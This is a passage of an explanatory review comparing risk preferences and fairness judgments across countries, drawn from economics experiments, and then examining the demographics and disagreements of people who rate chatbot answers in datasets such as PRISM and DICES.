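*Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions* (Hsee and Weber, 1999) reports that Chinese students take more financial risks than American students. Hsee and Weber asked 99 students in Chicago and 110 in Shanghai to make hypothetical choices between sure sums and coin tosses, such as $600 for certain or an even chance of $2,000. The Chinese version used the same numbers in yuan, because students in both cities spent about 300 units of their own currency a month.

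The Americans averaged 3.4 and the Chinese 4.2 on an index from 1 (most cautious) to 8 (most willing to take risks). Both groups predicted how students in each country would choose, and wrongly expected the Americans to take more risks. Hsee and Weber attributed this mistake to the stereotype that Americans are adventurous.

Hsee and Weber explain the real difference between Chinese and American risk-taking with the "cushion hypothesis". In a collectivist society, relatives are more likely to help someone who loses money, so the same gamble is less dangerous. If so, the difference should disappear when relatives' money can't help. They tested this with 66 students in Ohio and 65 in Shanghai, who made risky choices about investments, essay topics and headache medicine. The Chinese students took more risk with investments, averaging 2.63 against 2.26 on a four-point index, but the groups did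 not differ significantly over essays or medicine.

The Chinese students could also turn to about 6.5 relatives for financial help, compared with 3.4 for the Americans, while the numbers for emotional support were nearly equal. Once Hsee and Weber took the number of financial helpers into account, the effect of nationality was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that the helpers caused the difference, because family size wasn't randomly assigned and the effect of nationality was still more than half as strong as before by the same statistical test.

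In 1998, Weber and Hsee found that Americans rated the same financial gambles as riskier than Chinese participants did. The two groups may therefore be equally averse to risk but disagree about how risky the gambles are. L'Haridon and Vieider point out that differences in national income could also explain the findings, since China was much poorer than the United States.

Later comparisons have not produced a consistent ranking. In the paid 30-country experiment, Chinese students were only slightly less pessimistic about gains than American students. Falk and colleagues describe China, Japan and South Korea as consistently risk averse, while average willingness to take risks in the United States, Canada and Australia is above the world mean. China's economy changed greatly between the 1990s and 2012, and the studies asked different questions of different kinds of people, so it is hard to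 tell which of these differences explains the inconsistent results.

The results for essays and medicine are a further reason not to infer how people judge a chatbot's answers from their choices about money.

### Printed odds and learned odds

Participants in the studies described so far read the odds or imagined them from a description. People often learn odds by trying things out, and national differences may be smaller when they do. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) tested 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States.

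Participants first learned about eight symbols, which always appeared in the same four pairs. After each choice, they saw how many points both symbols had given. In one pair, one symbol gave 1 point 75% of the time and the other gave 1 point 25% of the time. Another pair had the same probabilities but gave 10 points.

The researchers then rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results. In one new pair, participants chose between a symbol with a 75% chance of 1 point, worth 0.75 points on average, and a symbol with a 25% chance of 10 points, worth 2.5. The less valuable symbol had been the better option in its original pair, while the more valuable symbol had been the worse option in its own. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, the study's 2023 preprint, reports that participants picked the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time. They seem to have remembered how each symbol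 compared with its original partner, but not how many points it was worth.

People in all 11 countries made this mistake, and its size did not differ significantly between countries. When participants saw the same two options with the odds and points written out, about 60% of their choices were correct. Countries differed in this percentage and in how often people gave up a sure point for a chance at 10 points.

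This is good evidence that the mistake occurs in very different societies. Whether its size is the same everywhere is less certain, because each country had only about 51 participants and some tests for overall country differences were close to the 5% significance threshold. Still, national differences in choices with printed odds may not predict the choices people learn from experience very well.

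### Buying prices and self-ratings

The 53-country student survey also covered gambles with only gains or only losses. In *Risk Preferences Around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2015), students in every country were on average risk averse over gains and risk seeking over losses. The degree of risk aversion differed between countries, and the team linked it to economic conditions and to Hofstede's measures of individualism and uncertainty avoidance.

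L'Haridon and Vieider object to how the survey asked about gambles. Students gave the highest price they would pay for a chance to win. A buyer who pays P for an even chance of 100 ends up either 100 − P ahead or P behind, so the gamble now includes a possible loss. If value is linear, the chances have equal weight and the buyer feels the price as a loss, the highest acceptable price satisfies

½(100 − P) = ½λP

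which gives P = 100/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the price is 50, and with λ = 2 it is about 33. Someone who is loss averse but otherwise neutral about risk will look strongly risk averse. In the 30-country experiment λ tended to be higher in poorer countries, so asking for buying prices could hide a greater willingness to take risks there.

L'Haridon and Vieider say that, for losses, students in the survey stated the price at which they would accept the gamble. Selling prices are usually higher than buying prices, which makes answers about gains and losses hard to compare. They add that the survey included too few gambles to estimate all the parts of prospect theory separately for each country.

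The cultural findings are also uncertain. L'Haridon and Vieider found that Hofstede's scales explained almost nothing about risk preferences in their data. In the Global Preference Survey, countries with higher uncertainty avoidance took less risk (a correlation of −0.38), but individualism was unrelated to risk taking. The uncertainty avoidance result is hard to interpret because two of the scale's four questions are about how often people feel nervous and how healthy they are.

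The Global Preference Survey avoids the problem with buying prices, but over half of its risk score comes from a self-rating, which can also reflect national habits in using rating scales. The survey's designers chose its questions using a paid test in Germany. For evidence from elsewhere, Falk and colleagues cite experiments by Vieider and others in which the self-rating predicted students' paid choices in many countries. Students in poor countries are probably more used to rating scales and percentages than most of their compatriots, so these results are weaker evidence about the general population.

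A broader check compares the survey answers with behaviour outside the survey. Falk and colleagues found that a person one standard deviation higher in risk taking was two to three percentage points more likely to own a business, and more risk-tolerant people also smoked more. These links were similar in most countries. The questions therefore seem to measure something about risk in poorer countries too, but this doesn't establish that a score of 7 means the same willingness to take risks in Ghana as in Germany.

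L'Haridon and Vieider argue that a question about willingness to take risks captures more than risk preferences. They cite an analysis of the Global Preference Survey in which national risk taking was strongly related to genetic diversity and only weakly to income. In their own experiment, they found the reverse. But genetic diversity was related to students' attitudes to gambles with unknown odds. People rating their general willingness to take risks may be thinking of situations where the odds are unknown.

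### Difficulty and noise

Even a choice made for real money reveals someone's risk preferences only if they can work out what the gamble is worth to them. To test whether people can do this, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked participants to value ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. That mirror is worth $2.50 to anyone, whatever their attitude to risk.

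Participants misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, and often by as much. Oprea found apparent probability weighting and loss aversion even in tasks that involved no probabilities or possible losses. People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoffs. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from mistakes in handling complexity.

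Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. The match came from the three-quarters of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. These participants also chose options that were worse whatever their taste for risk, 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The remaining quarter largely valued the mirrors correctly.

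Oprea replied the same year, objecting that the critics relied on medians. He argued that a small change in the data could overturn these and that they represent people's overall tendencies poorly. Simonsohn (2025) defended medians in *“Complexity” 2*. The choice between mean and median matters because errors on these tasks are lopsided. Someone who answers at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, so a few confused people can pull the mean well above $2.50 while hardly moving the median. But a median can hide a consistent error that fewer than half the participants make.

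Oprea also denied wanting to replace prospect theory with complexity. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea noted that prospect theory describes behaviour and that researchers have long been unsure what exactly it describes. The same curve could reflect a taste, a mistake or both. The critics' evidence makes it doubtful that complexity explains most of the pattern, but it doesn't show that people find ordinary lotteries easy to value.

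In *Decisions Under Uncertainty as Bayesian Inference on Choice Options* (2024), Vieider reached a related idea by modelling people who perceive odds and payoffs imprecisely and combine what they perceive with what they expect. Someone who expects chances to be around 50% and gives that expectation a weight of 20% will treat a 12.5% chance as 20% (0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 50) and an 87.5% chance as 80%. They will buy lottery tickets and turn down good bets even if they neither like nor dislike risk. If their perception is less precise, they rely more on the expectation, and both distortions grow.

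*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) also traces probability weighting to this kind of inference. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) examines how to measure difficulty directly, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines how to test models of inconsistent choice when people's preferences differ. The second question matters for any pooled data, since a group can look inconsistent because each member chooses inconsistently or because its members have different preferences.

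Noise can also distort comparisons between groups. A cautious person and a bold person who both answer at random will look alike, and whether they look cautious or bold depends on the choices offered, as with the European list for loss aversion. Meissner and colleagues warn that ignoring noise can therefore create false links between risk aversion and any characteristic that is associated with noisy answers, such as lower cognitive ability.

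The same problem could affect the 30-country experiment, since choices were noisier in poorer countries. For every gamble on €20 or nothing, the middle of the choice list was €10. In the table of certainty equivalents above, the values of the one-in-eight and seven-in-eight chances are both closer to €10 in the poorer country than at American income. This pattern would appear if people who were unsure of their answers drifted toward the middle. L'Haridon and Vieider allowed for random error, but they assumed it was equally likely to raise or lower an answer, so their method would not remove a consistent bias toward the middle.

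However, a pull toward the middle cannot explain the result for the even chance. It could raise the certainty equivalent from €9.40 to €10 at most, and the estimate for the poorer country is €10.40. Some of the extra risk-taking therefore seems real, or at least seems to reflect greater optimism about winning, though probably less of it than the figures for small chances suggest.

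## Fairness judgments across societies

In every society where researchers have run bargaining or sharing games, many people have given up money to treat a stranger more fairly or to deny someone an unfair gain. Societies differ in how much people offer, which offers they refuse, whom they punish and whether they think luck entitles anyone to a bigger share. People who look fair-minded on one of these measures can look quite different on another.

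### Offers and refusals among students

In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues compared ultimatum bargaining among students in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In each of ten rounds, the students divided 1,000 tokens with a new partner. The experimenters from the other three cities also ran sessions in Pittsburgh to check whether differences came from the experimenter. By the last round, the most common offer was 500 tokens in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, about 450 in Tokyo and 400 in Jerusalem.

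The lower offers in Jerusalem and Tokyo did not lead to more refusals, because responders there were more willing to accept a given amount below half. If proposers had simply been greedier than responders would tolerate, more bargains would have failed. Roth and colleagues concluded that people in each city shared an idea of a reasonable offer, and that this idea differed between cities.

The same team also ran a market game in which nine buyers competed to buy one object from a single seller. In all four cities, prices soon rose until the seller received almost all the gains from the trade. The differences between cities disappeared in this game, where no buyer could enforce a fair price.

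In 2004, Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders' behaviour differed between regions, but proposers' did not. Standard measures of national culture, including Hofstede's, explained almost none of the variation, except that proposers offered less in countries where people report more respect for authority. Pooling studies with different instructions and payments adds a lot of noise, so the analysis could easily have missed real differences in offers.

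Refusing a low offer costs little when only a few dollars are at stake, so researchers have also run the experiment with larger sums. In Indonesia in the 1990s, Lisa Cameron used sums of up to three times the participants' average monthly spending. Proposers offered about the same percentage as before, but responders accepted low percentages more readily. Steffen Andersen and colleagues went further in 2011 in villages in north-east India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of work. At that stake, responders rejected almost no offers, even though many were low. People will give up money to reject an unfair split, but only up to a point, so comparisons between countries need stakes of similar local value.

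### Small-scale societies

Nearly all the early participants were university students, who may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, therefore ran the games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Participants usually played for money, typically a day's local wages or more, and the researchers excluded people who did not seem to understand the rules. The table shows the team's early results for some of the groups.

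| Group | Main livelihood | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Shifting farming | 26% | 5% |
| Hadza (small camps), Tanzania | Foraging | 27% | 28% |
| Mapuche, Chile | Small farms | 34% | 7% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Farming and foraging | 37% | 0% |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Farming and foraging | 38% | 40% |
| Hadza (large camp), Tanzania | Foraging | 40% | 19% |
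| Au, Papua New Guinea | Farming and foraging | 43% | 27% |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 4% |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 51% | 0% |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting | 58% | 0% |

Average offers in industrial societies are usually close to 44%, so this range is far wider than any Roth's team saw among students. No group behaved as pure self-interest predicts, but the Machiguenga came fairly close, since proposers offered little and responders accepted nearly every offer.

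Societies with lower offers did not consistently refuse more often. The Tsimane offered less than the Au and never refused, while the Au and Gnau sometimes turned down more than half of the money. In both of these New Guinea societies, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver, who can ask for repayment at an inconvenient time. Refusing 60% of the money may have been a sensible way to avoid that obligation, so it is weak evidence that the responder thought the split unfair.

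Other groups also seem to have treated the game as something familiar. Lamalera whalers work in large crews and divide each catch according to detailed rules, and Aché hunters share meat with the whole camp. When the Orma played a game about contributing to a common pot, they called it the *harambee* game, after the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as a village school.

The results are hard to interpret as national or ethnic levels of fairness, because the same person might offer half when a game resembles sharing meat and much less when it resembles a windfall. The table shows real differences in what people did with money, but these may partly reflect which everyday rule each group applied.

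### Do markets make people fairer?

Henrich and colleagues found that personal characteristics such as wealth, age and sex did not explain how people played, either within groups or between them. Two characteristics of whole societies together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in average offers between groups. Offers were higher where people bought and sold more, which the team called market integration, and where making a living depended on cooperating with people outside the family.

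Those figures rested on fewer than 20 data points and on rankings that the field researchers had made themselves. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) retested the idea in 15 populations with a better measure, the percentage of a household's calories that it bought. The study used the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a third game in which an onlooker could spend money to punish a proposer for being stingy to someone else.

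Offers again rose with market integration. They were also higher among followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam, though not on every measure. The team's model predicted higher offers in a society that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that grows or gathers all its food and has a local religion. The predicted difference was about 23 percentage points in the dictator game, 20 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third game.

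Punishment followed a different pattern and was more common in larger communities. Henrich and colleagues argue that gossip can enforce norms in a village, but a town of strangers needs people who are willing to punish a cheat they will never meet again. This explanation is plausible, but community size could also be a stand-in for policing, schooling or anything else that larger places have more of.

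The link between markets and offers is also a correlation, and people who were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade with them. Markets cannot be the only source of sharing, because the Hadza bought almost none of their food but still gave away about a quarter of the money in the dictator game.

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace further objected in 2011 that comparing one village per society cannot show whether villages differ because of culture or local conditions, such as population size. They ran a common-pot game in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Contributions varied about as much between these villages as other researchers had found between different societies, and population characteristics explained a significant part of the variation. This makes a single village a poor basis for describing a whole people, but it does not overturn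 the market result, because their game was not the ultimatum game.

In Evonomics, Joseph Henrich interprets the results more narrowly. He argues that the games measure "market norms" for brief cash dealings with strangers. A person in a small-scale society who makes a low offer keeps more for relatives and friends, which may be what local morality demands. On this reading, market integration predicts how people treat anonymous strangers, but not whether they are generous in general.

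Later evidence supports the distinction. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about how their altruism depends on their relationship to the recipient. In countries where people favoured their own circle less, they also trusted a wider range of others. An experiment that hides the other player's identity therefore measures only generosity towards an anonymous person, which differs from other kinds of generosity more in some countries than in others.

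### Children in seven societies

Peter Blake and colleagues reported in 2015 on 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The two children sat facing each other, and an adult laid out sweets for both. One child could pull one handle to accept the division or a second handle to reject it, in which case neither child got any sweets.

In all seven societies, children eventually began to reject divisions that gave them one sweet and their partner four. The age varied, but they usually did so by middle childhood. Rejecting four sweets because the partner had only one was much rarer, and only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda did it reliably.

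A child who turns down one sweet so that someone else will not get four may be acting out of fairness or envy. Turning down four sweets when the other person would get one is harder to explain selfishly, although a child who is being watched may want to look fair. Aversion to getting less appears to be widespread, while aversion to getting more seems to depend on what children learn. Blake and colleagues suggested that contact with Western teachers might explain the Ugandan result, but this is only a guess because the children in each country came from a small number of places.

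### Punishing people who contribute

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that costly punishment, which economists often treat as a sign that people care about fairness, is a much better sign of it in some places than in others. They recruited 1,120 participants, nearly all students, in 16 cities to play a public goods game, in which people decide how much to put into a common project.

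Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it cost the contributor a net 0.6 and earned the group 1.6 in total. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If one person kept everything while the others contributed everything, the free rider ended up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

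The groups played ten rounds like this and ten in which members could also punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each token a member spent on punishment took three from the target. Participants did not learn who had punished them.

Participants in all 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied punished free riders to a fairly similar extent. The cities differed in how often participants punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had, which is called antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and common in Muscat, Athens, Riyadh, Samara and Minsk. In some cities, participants spent about as much on punishing generous contributors as on punishing free riders.

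Without punishment, average contributions in the game ranged from about 5 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen. With punishment, the range widened to between 5.7 in Athens and 18 in Boston. Punishment nearly doubled or tripled contributions in some cities but raised them very little in others, and contributions under punishment were generally lower in cities with more antisocial punishment.

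Some of the antisocial punishment looks like revenge. In many cities, people who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished high contributors more in the next, presumably because they guessed who had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. With only 16 cities, averaging 70 participants each, these links are suggestive at best, and students in Athens or Muscat may not behave like other Greeks or Omanis. But the contrast between cities is too large to dismiss, so an experimenter who counts how often people punish without checking whom they punish could mistake retaliation for a concern with fairness.

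### Luck and merit in 60 countries

People's offers, refusals and punishments reflect both their idea of fairness and their own interests. Researchers can study the idea of fairness more cleanly by asking people, whom economists call spectators, to divide money between two others. An annotator rating a chatbot's advice about how two siblings should split an inheritance also has nothing personally to gain from either answer. Spectator experiments are therefore closer to an annotator's task than the ultimatum game is, although they still concern money rather than text.

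*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest such experiment. In 2018, Gallup interviewed about 65,800 people in 60 countries, with at least 1,000 in each and more than 3,600 in China. Each respondent made a real decision about two people who had done a job through an online marketplace. One had earned $6, adjusted for local prices, and the other nothing.

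The researchers randomly divided the respondents among three versions. In one, a lottery had decided who got the money. In another, it went to the more productive worker. The third was again a lottery, but half of any money moved to the other worker was lost. Spectators had these options:

| Decision | Payments if moving money is free | Payments if half is lost | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
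| Leave it alone | $6 and $0 | $6 and $0 | 1 |
| Share some | $4.50 and $1.50 | $3.60 and $1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalize | $3 and $3 | $2 and $2 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. For two people, it is the difference between their payments divided by the total. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, an article on a 2025 version of the research, reports that spectators left an average Gini of 0.37 when a lottery picked the winner. Making it costly to move money raised this by 0.05. Telling spectators that the winner had worked more productively raised it by 0.26 in the 2020 analysis and by 0.31 in Il Sole 24 Ore's figures, so the source of the inequality had at least five times the effect of the cost of redistribution.

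Differences between countries were much larger than differences by sex or education. In the 2020 analysis, women left a Gini coefficient 0.013 lower than men did, and people with more education hardly differed from those with less. Norwegians accepted the least inequality due to luck, followed by Canadians and the Dutch, while the Chinese accepted the most, followed by the Vietnamese and Indians. When the winner had been more productive, Bangladeshis and Tanzanians left the least inequality, and the Vietnamese and Estonians left the most.

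Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, use these choices to estimate how many people in each country hold each of three views:

- Egalitarians consider both kinds of inequality unfair. Their share is the percentage of spectators who equalize even when the winner was more productive.
- Libertarians accept both kinds. Their share is the percentage who leave some inequality when the winner was lucky.
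- Meritocrats accept inequality from performance but not from luck. Their share is the percentage who leave inequality in the merit version minus the percentage who do so in the luck version.

For example, if 75% of a country's spectators leave the productive worker with more and 25% leave the lucky one with more, the estimate is 25% egalitarians, 25% libertarians and 50% meritocrats. Each spectator saw only one version, so the method can estimate each group's share of the population without identifying which group any individual belongs to. It also assumes that nobody rewards luck while refusing to reward merit.

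The share of meritocrats was higher in richer countries (its correlation with the logarithm of income per head was 0.62) and small in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release for the version published in September 2026, adds that merit-based views are most common in countries that are rich, democratic, more equal and more individualistic. In the release, Ingvild Almås describes the pattern as a contrast between Western and non-Western societies.

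In the 2020 analysis, the gap between merit and luck was larger in Egypt, Turkey and Jordan than in the United States, Switzerland, France or Britain. Germany's gap was close to Kazakhstan's, and Spain's was smaller than Malawi's. Most countries had only a few hundred people per version, so countries ranked next to each other are often too close to separate. Still, the high ranking of three Middle Eastern countries is hard to reconcile with a purely Western ideal.

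In an earlier spectator experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians, whatever its source. The proportion of meritocrats was similar in both countries, and the difference arose because the United States had more libertarians and Norway had more egalitarians. Merit raised accepted inequality slightly more among Americans in that experiment, but more among Norwegians in the 60-country experiment. Grimalda and Farina also found that Americans do not reward merit more than people in Italy, Germany and Norway do. Americans seem to differ in being more tolerant of inequality that comes from luck.

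People who left less inequality between the two workers in the experiment also wanted more government redistribution. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) also found that support for taxes and transfers differed greatly between the three types in the United States and five European countries. Small sums are not obviously a problem for this method, since *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high stakes did not significantly change the fairness preferences it measured. It also found that most people fell somewhere between the strict types, so sorting everyone into three types exaggerates how sharply people disagree.

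### Does leaving the money alone mean approving of it?

The Chinese result has attracted the most scrutiny. China has selected officials by examination for many centuries, yet its spectators treated a lottery winner almost like a more productive worker. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many Chinese respondents did not approve of the inequality but were reluctant to interfere. Approval and reluctance would look the same in the 60-country experiment, because doing nothing always left one worker with everything.

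Belguise and colleagues gave a similar task to students at elite universities in China and France. Half the students saw an initial split of 12 units to 0, and the other half saw one of 7 to 5. Someone who likes inequality should want to make the 7–5 split more unequal, while someone reluctant to interfere should keep whichever split they are shown.

The Chinese students kept the starting split more often than the French in every scenario, including when it was fairly equal. As a group, the Chinese students distinguished only slightly between merit and luck. Those who changed the split distinguished clearly between the two, and when the starting split was 12–0, they gave the loser about as much as the French did.

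Removing those students is debatable, because someone who believes that every outcome of a fair procedure is fair would also keep both splits. The excluded group therefore probably contains some real libertarians. But the Chinese students were more willing to change the 12–0 split than the 7–5 one, which suggests that they saw it as worse and weighed this against their discomfort at intervening. Reluctance to intervene was also stronger among the children of workers and farmers than among students whose families had closer ties to private business. Belguise and colleagues take this as a sign that some students felt such decisions were not theirs to make.

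An earlier experiment shows that the way options are presented affects spectators' choices outside China too. When researchers made the option of not redistributing more prominent, the share of spectators who took it rose from 12% to 38%. This 26-point increase is comparable to many of the gaps between countries in the 60-country study.

Research on attitudes to inequality between children has found the same contrast with Norway but does not settle the dispute. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) reports that more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute a reward given to only one of two children who had done the same task. Norwegians were far more inclined to equalize. Here too, doing nothing left one child with everything, so reluctance to interfere could have contributed to the result.

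Translation is another difficulty. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers behind the 60-country study, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures have no concept of luck, because they believe everything that happens has a meaning. A spectator who sees a lottery win as deserved or destined could let the winner keep the money, even if they agree with the Norwegians that undeserved money should be shared.

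There is good evidence that Chinese spectators leave more lottery-based inequality in place. It is still unknown how many of them consider that inequality fair, because the only test that varied the starting split used elite students.

### What the societies have in common

Some findings recur nearly everywhere. No small-scale society or student group divided money as if its members cared only about their own share. Children in all seven countries came to refuse the smaller portion, and participants in all 16 cities paid to punish free riders. Spectators around the world accepted more inequality when it reflected performance, although in China and India the difference was slight.

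The evidence does not support ranking societies on a single scale of fairness. Students in Athens were among the most likely to punish generous contributors, but Greek spectators distinguished merit from luck more sharply than Americans did. China ranked highest in accepting inequality due to luck, but students in the Chinese city of Chengdu punished generous contributors about as rarely as students in Western Europe. Part of the mismatch must come from comparing students with national samples, but the tasks also required people to do different things. As with attitudes to risk, people within a country differ widely. The abstract of *Fairness Across the World* reports considerable support for egalitarian and libertarian views in many countries.

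## Who rates model answers, and how their judgments differ

Companies that train chatbots publish little about the people who rate their answers, so most of the evidence comes from datasets that researchers have built. In these datasets, annotators' judgments differ somewhat by country, age and ethnicity, but people within the same group also disagree a great deal. None of the datasets records how annotators feel about gambles or losses.

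### The people hired to rate answers

The fullest account from a leading company is a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, which describes how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters of these respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. They followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written, so their choices reflected the researchers' priorities as well as their own.

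Other early datasets also relied on small groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made the 169,352 comparisons in a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. That is nearly 1,500 comparisons per person, enough for one person's habits to affect the data.

Companies have said less about their later models. OpenAI's reports on GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) contain no survey of annotators. In its report on the first Gemini models (2023), Google promises at least a local living wage, and Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay. None of the four documents gives the number of annotators, the countries they live in or an hourly rate, so outsiders can't check whether the people who shaped these models resemble the people who use them.

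Annotators in research datasets may not represent the commercial workforce. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) write in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* that crowd workers come disproportionately from poorer regions. But researchers often recruit through Prolific, a website for paid studies, where workers outside the United States and Britain are mostly in Europe and North America.

### Datasets that record who the annotator is

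Five public datasets link each judgment to information about the person who made it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people around the world to talk to chatbots and score the answers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), participants rated how offensive social media comments were. These are not model answers, but developers use similar ratings to build safety filters for chatbots. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, created Community Alignment, in which annotators choose the best of four answers. The newest dataset, HUMAINE, comes from Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how its participants compared pairs of chatbots.

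| Dataset | Annotators | Countries | Task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Score answers on a slider | £9 an hour |
| DICES, larger set | 173 | India, United States | Judge the safety of 990 conversations | In line with living wage laws |
| DICES, smaller set | 123 | United States | Judge the safety of 350 conversations | In line with living wage laws |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 21 | Rate comments on a five-point scale | Above market rates |
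| Community Alignment | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Choose the best of four answers | $28–90 an hour |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | United States, United Kingdom | Compare two chatbots | £9 an hour |

### Scores from around the world

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to include some about their values and some that were controversial. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see.

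The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because when Kirk and colleagues drew 100 participants at random, the differences between the top ten models largely disappeared.

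Conversation topics could also explain part of the regional differences. A model that handles religion badly will do poorly in a region where people often ask about religion. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by including only participants who had equal numbers of neutral, value-related and controversial conversations, but controversial conversations may be about abortion in one country and immigration in another. They also did not separate regional differences from differences between individuals, so PRISM does not establish that people in different regions would score the same answer differently.

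In 40 cases in the data, different people happened to score identical answers to the same message, and the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. One chatbot's greeting received scores of 24, 100 and 1. In 44 other cases, one person scored identical answers from two or more models, and the scores differed by 6 points on average. Most people therefore scored identical answers fairly consistently, but their scores were often far from other people's. The contrast is probably exaggerated, since a person who sees two identical answers side by side can easily match the scores. Many of the shared messages were also just greetings.

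*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to test how well an existing reward model predicted preferences in seven countries. The reward model picked the answer that the participant had scored higher in 64% of pairs for South Africans and 52% for Mexicans, when guessing would be right in 50%. A language model trained on its scores would therefore serve South Africans better than Mexicans. But the test used only about 15% of each country's participants, and they had chosen their own topics, so the exact ranking of countries is unreliable.

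### Judging the same conversation

In the smaller DICES set, every annotator judged all 350 conversations, so differences in topic cannot explain why their ratings differed. Other workers had written these conversations to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. Annotators answered 16 questions about matters such as bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

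*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) reports that 70% of Black annotators and 36% of White annotators called one chatbot conversation unsafe. In it, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they get back. Only 23 Black and 25 White annotators took part, but the gap is large, and the history of racist violence in the United States is an obvious explanation for it.

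Homan and colleagues analysed all the conversations in both DICES sets with a statistical model that accounted for differences in how strict annotators were and how bad the conversations were. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but combinations of them did. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also had an effect, but the paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it. The analysis compared ethnic groups and did not estimate a separate difference between India and the United States.

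The identities of the annotator and the conversation accounted for about 59% of the variation in judgments. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the stage of data collection raised this to about 60%. Background can still matter, because it explains some of the differences between individual annotators, but demographic labels add little information once an annotator's strictness is known.

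An annotator's job also seems to matter. Safety specialists at Google judged the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of ordinary annotators on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. A company that relies on its own specialists would therefore train a more cautious model than one that relies on the majority of ordinary annotators.

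### Countries and individuals

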